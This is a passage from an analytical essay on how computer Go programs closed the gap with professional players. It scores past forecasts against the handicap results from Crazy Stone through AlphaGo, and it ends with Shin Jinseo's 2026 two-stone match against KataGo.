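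One year without progress is weak evidence that programs had hit a wall. The Ing Cup record also showed no progress in some years, though it averaged nearly a stone a year over the whole period. But O Meien also suggested that programs were going wrong by ignoring the scores of their playouts. He knew they had a good reason to do so, because early programs that used the score were weak and became much stronger when they switched to wins and losses. Still, he wondered whether a program might need different information later in its development. It could, for example, analyse the final positions and relate them to the scores.

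He also suggested combining programs with different strengths. Some were better at solving local problems than at winning whole games, so a hybrid could use the playouts to choose the program that suited the position. The programmer he asked did not much like the idea.

Programs did misjudge local fights, and both suggestions addressed that problem. A solver for such fights would have helped most directly. Using the score would have helped less, because playouts that are wrong about which group survives also produce wrong scores and final positions.

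Levinovitz also thought that programs might need a breakthrough as large as MCTS, and he based this on research into human players. Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, had studied how well a player's next move can be predicted from the stones around it. The work is probably *The aggregate complexity of decisions in the game of Go* (2011), which measured how predictable experts are as their skill changes, at the level that programs had not yet reached. It looked at the corners of the board, where players often follow well-known sequences.

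Moves became steadily more predictable as players improved to nearly professional strength, then became less predictable. Harré had not expected this and did not know the reason. His best guess was that stones elsewhere on the board had begun to influence the choice of move in a new way. *Distinguishing humans from computers in the game of go* (2017) later summarised the finding by saying that professional moves are less predictable than amateur ones within a fixed region.

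Because of this, Levinovitz thought the recent lack of progress might reflect the same barrier that separates amateurs from professionals. Fotland told him that programs had also stalled in the 1990s, at a point where many amateurs stop improving, because the programs could handle local fights but not the whole board.

Harré's result is weak evidence about what a program can learn, however. A program doesn't have to predict a professional's moves to beat them, and it can use the whole board, whereas the study covered only one corner by design. The result does suggest that local patterns, such as the three-by-three ones that guided the playouts, would capture less and less of what the strongest players do.

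Hardly anyone said what the new idea might be. In a comment on the May 2014 blog post, Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, which means training a many-layered network by rewarding it for good results. Someone replied that people had surely tried "lots of buzzwords". Lamb answered that this was a specific algorithm that had worked on other games, but he did not expect it to match the best Go programs. Schaeffer and colleagues were no more hopeful about learning by self-play in programs that must learn any game from its rules alone. They wrote that there had been "no truly successful approaches to machine learning" in that area.

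### Where the forecasts parted

None of these people gave a date as early as 2016, although progress of one stone a year implied it. Those who expected programs to catch up seem either to have assumed that progress would slow down or not to have worked out the date. They disagreed more openly about the method. Schaeffer and colleagues thought that refining MCTS would be enough, O Meien and Levinovitz suspected that it would not, and Hsu had never thought it would.

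People also disagreed about how much computing power would matter. Hsu's forecast depended on it almost entirely. The programmers Levinovitz met in 2014 thought it would matter little compared with the quality of the code, and they could point to the cup, where Crazy Stone and Zen ran on 64 cores and some weaker entrants used as many as 2,048. According to Computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, but MCTS then made them useful again because a program can run many playouts at the same time.

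Grace estimated that hardware accounted for roughly half of all progress. In the middle of the range, a program had about a 65 per cent chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power, though each further doubling helped less. If processors double in power every two years, as Wedd assumes, half a stone a year from hardware amounts to one stone per doubling. Norvig's hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so at that average rate it would have been worth more than six stones, and only four were still needed.

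The obvious objection to this sum is diminishing returns, but programmers could have checked how serious they were. Mike Novack, another member of the forum, pointed out that for a program based on playouts, a hundred times more hardware is nearly equivalent to a hundred times more thinking time. Any team could let its program think for that long and see how much stronger it became, and Novack would have been surprised if the teams did not already know the answer. Coulom said of one of the games Crazy Stone lost to Dickhut that autumn that a thousand times more power would not have saved it, which suggests that he knew the answer for some positions.

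## How the gap closed and how the forecasts fared

At each of the first four Densei-sen, from 2013 to 2016, the professional won one game and lost the other. The handicap fell by only one stone over that period. At the fifth, in March 2017, the programs won both games without a handicap.

| Year | Professional | Program that won | Program that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Ishida Yoshio | Crazy Stone, 4 stones | Zen, 4 stones |
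| 2014 | Yoda Norimoto | Crazy Stone, 4 stones | Zen, 4 stones |
| 2015 | Cho Chikun | DolBaram, 4 stones | Crazy Stone, 3 stones |
| 2016 | Kobayashi Koichi | Zen, 3 stones | DarkForest, 3 stones |
| 2017 | Ichiriki Ryo | Fine Art and DeepZenGo, even games | None |

Sources disagree about which program lost to Cho in 2015. Power (2015), in *The Power Report*, names Zen, but he also reports that Zen lost in the quarterfinals of the cup, so it would not have qualified. The table at computer-go.info lists Crazy Stone, which won the cup that year.

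### One stone in three years

If the right handicap was about four stones in 2013 and three in 2016, the programs gained one stone in three years. At that pace they would have closed the remaining three-stone gap in 2025, a year later than Coulom had guessed.

Some results from 2015 suggest that even one stone overstates the programs' improvement. Chou Ping-Chiang, a 6-dan professional, beat Zen twice at four stones that year and lost only when he gave it five. In a November match, Lian Xiao, one of China's best players, beat DolBaram at four stones and at five, then lost at six. Cho had lost to the same program at four stones in March, so it probably mattered a good deal that Lian was in his prime and Cho was not. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* puts the best Monte Carlo programs at roughly 6-dan in 2015, the grade Ishida had given Crazy Stone two years earlier.

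### AlphaGo

Five weeks before Lian's match, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten a professional without a handicap, but hardly anyone knew. DeepMind was a London company that Google had bought in 2014. AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, behind closed doors from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won 5–0. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. Eleven days later Zen beat Ida Atsushi, an 8-dan, but still with a four-stone handicap.

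Fan was a weaker opponent than Ishida or the best player in the world. By Nick Wedd's conversion, a 2-dan professional like Fan is more than two stones weaker than a 9-dan like Ishida, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* put Fan outside the world's top 300.

AlphaGo's games against other programs were better evidence of its strength. Running on one machine, it won 494 of 495 games against programs such as Crazy Stone and Zen, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Silver and Hassabis (2016), announcing the result for DeepMind, gave the total as 500, probably rounded. They also reported that AlphaGo beat these programs after giving them four free moves. Ishida and Yoda had won half their games against Crazy Stone and Zen at the same four-stone handicap. If these handicap results can be compared, AlphaGo was already at least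 as strong as Ishida and Yoda.

Experts still expected AlphaGo to lose its next match, against Lee Sedol in March 2016. David Fotland called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented", but he and Jonathan Schaeffer both predicted that Lee would win. Lee expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day, but AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

Lee had judged AlphaGo by its games against Fan, and it had improved a lot since then. DeepMind later said that the March version could give the October version three stones. Handicaps between two versions of one program may not carry over to games against people, but Zen and DarkForest also needed three stones against Kobayashi that month. A still stronger version won 60 quick online games against professionals without a loss around New Year 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

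### What AlphaGo added to the search

The main new ingredient was a neural network, a program with millions of numbers that its makers adjust, using examples, to make its outputs more accurate. An early sign of what such networks could do in Go came in December 2014, when Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* described one trained to predict an expert's move from the whole board position. It was right 41 per cent of the time on one collection of games and 44 per cent on another.

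A few people had tried this before. A network from 2003 predicted 25 per cent of moves and always lost to GNU Go, a free program that did not use Monte Carlo methods. Clark and Storkey's network consistently beat GNU Go and won some games against Fuego, although it did not look ahead and used a fraction of Fuego's time. They suggested that pattern recognition "might be the missing element" that set people apart from programs, and that a program could use it to rule out most moves and search only the rest. They also found that bigger networks nearly always predicted better, with no sign yet of a limit.

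AlphaGo did what they suggested and added a way of judging positions. DeepMind trained it in three stages:

1. A "policy network" learned to predict human moves from 28.4 million positions played on the server KGS. It reached 57 per cent. Playing its own predictions with no search, it won 11 per cent of games against Pachi, an open-source Monte Carlo program.
2. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it after each batch of 128 games to make its winning moves more likely. This raised its score against Pachi to 85 per cent, still with no search.
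3. The improved copy played 30 million games against itself. From these, DeepMind trained a "value network" to look at a position and estimate who would win.

During a game, AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search much like Crazy Stone's, with two changes. The search used the policy network to choose which moves to try first, so it spent little time on bad ones. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo still ran a playout, but it averaged the result with the value network's estimate. If the value network estimated Black's chance of winning at 60 per cent and Black won the playout, the position scored 0.8.

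The second change addressed the misjudged local fights that had hurt Crazy Stone against Dickhut. The value network can evaluate such a fight without playing it out because it was trained on millions of positions with known outcomes.

Narrowing the search also had a drawback, which showed in the one game Lee won. AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's move 78, which its networks had rated unlikely, and it then played badly and lost. Fortune (2016) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, called the loss a valuable learning tool. By June the team had fixed the fault.

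### Zen in 2016

Zen's programmer, Ojima Yoji, started adding neural networks after AlphaGo's victories, and Zen's results soon improved. Between June and August 2016, it played five games against professionals with a two-stone handicap in its favor and won three. In November it played Cho Chikun three times with no handicap and won once. Twenty months earlier, Cho had beaten the winner of the UEC Cup while giving it three stones.

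Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9-dan, played Zen so often that his results help show how the gap closed. He lost to it in 2012 while giving it four stones. In July 2016 he lost at three stones but won at two, and in August he won at two again, against a version with no value network. In July 2017 he played Zen twice without a handicap and lost both games.

The yearly codecentric match between a Go program and a German amateur 6-dan shows the same sudden change. Dickhut beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, but Zen beat Lukas Krämer 3–1 in 2016.

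By March 2017 the program, now also called DeepZenGo, was good enough to enter a small world championship in Japan with three of the best human players. It beat Iyama Yuta and lost to Mi Yuting of China and Park Junghwan of Korea. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* attributes the loss against Mi to komi. DeepZenGo's value network had learned from games with 7.5 points of komi, but this event used 6.5, so it could misjudge games decided by a single point. One of its developers then proposed running the playouts with 5.5 points, so that the playouts and the network would average 6.5.

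Later that month DeepZenGo and Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ichiriki in the last Densei-sen.

### Whether computing power mattered

DeepMind published AlphaGo's strength on different machines in Elo points. On this scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The figures are for games played at two seconds a move.

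| Processors | Graphics chips | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Adding a second graphics chip made the program much stronger, presumably because a single chip could not keep up with the search. After that the gains were much smaller. Going from 8 chips to 176 added 250 rating points, which implies that the larger machine would win about 81 per cent of games against the smaller one. DeepMind measured 77 per cent. The increase was four and a half doublings, so each doubling added about 56 points on average, which gives the program a 58 per cent chance of beating a copy with half the hardware. Grace's middle estimate for earlier programs was 65 per cent.

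Scientific American called the improvement from the larger network of machines marginal, which slightly understates it, but training improved AlphaGo far more. The version that beat Lee was about 600 rating points stronger than the one that beat Fan, on a similar amount of hardware. The version that beat Ke was another 1,100 points stronger and needed only one machine with four of Google's own chips, down from 48 chips for the version that beat Lee. These ratings come largely from games between programs, so they may exaggerate the gains against people.

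Zen's hardware supports the same conclusion. Zen played Cho on a single computer with 44 processor cores and four graphics cards, while Crazy Stone had probably used 64 cores to beat Ishida with a four-stone handicap.

The programmers Levinovitz met in 2014 were therefore mostly right that good code would matter more than fast machines, at least during a game. But Silver and Hassabis wrote that training took "a huge amount of compute power", and a programmer working alone would have found it hard to generate 30 million games.

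### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | What it predicted | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | A hundred years, maybe longer | It took 19 |
| Hsu, 2007 | World-champion strength by 2017 | Right |
| Straight line through the handicaps of 2008 and 2012 | Level with a veteran 9-dan in mid-2016 | Right to within months |
| Shogi programmer quoted by O Meien, 2013 | First wins over professionals in about 2023 | About eight years too late |
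| Coulom, March 2014 | A win without handicap in maybe ten years | About eight years too late |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A win over the world champion in about a decade | Six to eight years too late |
| Fotland and Schaeffer, January 2016 | Lee would beat AlphaGo | Wrong |

Hsu predicted the date correctly but not the method, because AlphaGo was a Monte Carlo program rather than a faster Deep Blue. He was right that the machine would have to ignore most possible moves, but he wanted to rule them out by calculation. AlphaGo had instead learned which moves good players choose. Nobody built Hsu's machine, so his method might also have worked, but the correct date isn't evidence that it would have.

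The straight-line forecast gave the right date, with Zen winning its even game against Cho in November 2016, but the programs had not improved at the steady rate it assumed. They stayed almost flat from 2012 to early 2016, then gained three stones in about a year. Forecasts fitted to the handicaps of 2013 or 2014 took the slowdown into account and gave dates that were years too late. This is weak evidence for ignoring slowdowns, because the more cautious forecasts would have looked better if DeepMind had started two years later.

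Coulom's forecast of ten years was poor for Go programs in general but good for programs like his own, which were gaining a third of a stone a year. Bostrom was roughly right about how fast programs were improving but overestimated how much they still had to improve.

O Meien and Levinovitz had suspected that the existing method would not be enough, and they were right, as the programs of 2015 showed. But needing a new method did not mean a long wait. Norvig's doubts about a Deep Blue for Go appeared in March 2014, Clark and Storkey published their network that December, and AlphaGo beat Fan ten months later. Fairbairn's argument about the last four stones also failed, because Zen gained most of them in a year, though they may be very hard for a person to gain.

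O Meien's forecast held up best, because he had allowed for the possibility that an unforeseen approach might suddenly appear. His suggestion about using the score and the final position also proved sound. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* describes a network that estimates the chance of winning at many komi values and predicts who will own each point at the end. A program using it won 67.6 per cent of games against the same program with an ordinary value network.

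Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto were right that MCTS would reach the top, but it did so with far more than "a dash of knowledge", and that knowledge came from the kind of machine learning they thought had not yet worked. In May 2014 the blog commenter Alex Lamb named the right technique but did not expect it to match the best Go programs. The *Wired* reader's worry about small budgets was also reasonable, since AlphaGo had a team of 20 and Google's computers.

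### The gap in 2026

Once programs were stronger than every professional, measuring the gap meant giving the handicap to the human player. The best recent test took place in Seoul in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones in a three-game match against KataGo, a leading open-source program. Efimenko (2026) explains in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* that the match would have been pointless without a handicap, because people can no longer compete with the top programs.

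Two stones gave Shin a lead of about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He lost the first game. The newspaper's report, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), quotes him as saying KataGo's unexpected opening had wiped out all his preparation within two moves. He had hoped to lead by about 13 points in the middle of the game, which he thought would be enough to survive the endgame. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

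The conditions favoured Shin. 이 (2026) reports in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* that he had five hours a game, while KataGo had at most 20 seconds a move and ran on four graphics cards. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Efimenko writes that the organisers meant the stones and extra time together to give each side a roughly equal chance.

A 2–1 result fits that, but three games cannot show much, because a player with a 30 per cent chance in each game would still win such a match about 22 per cent of the time. KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at two stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), and before the match most people in the Go world thought one win would be a success for Shin. So the gap between the best player and the best programs is probably more than two stones when both have equal time.

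In the last game Shin avoided fights and added to his territory, much as Zen had done against Takemiya in 2012, when it was the program that received the handicap stones.
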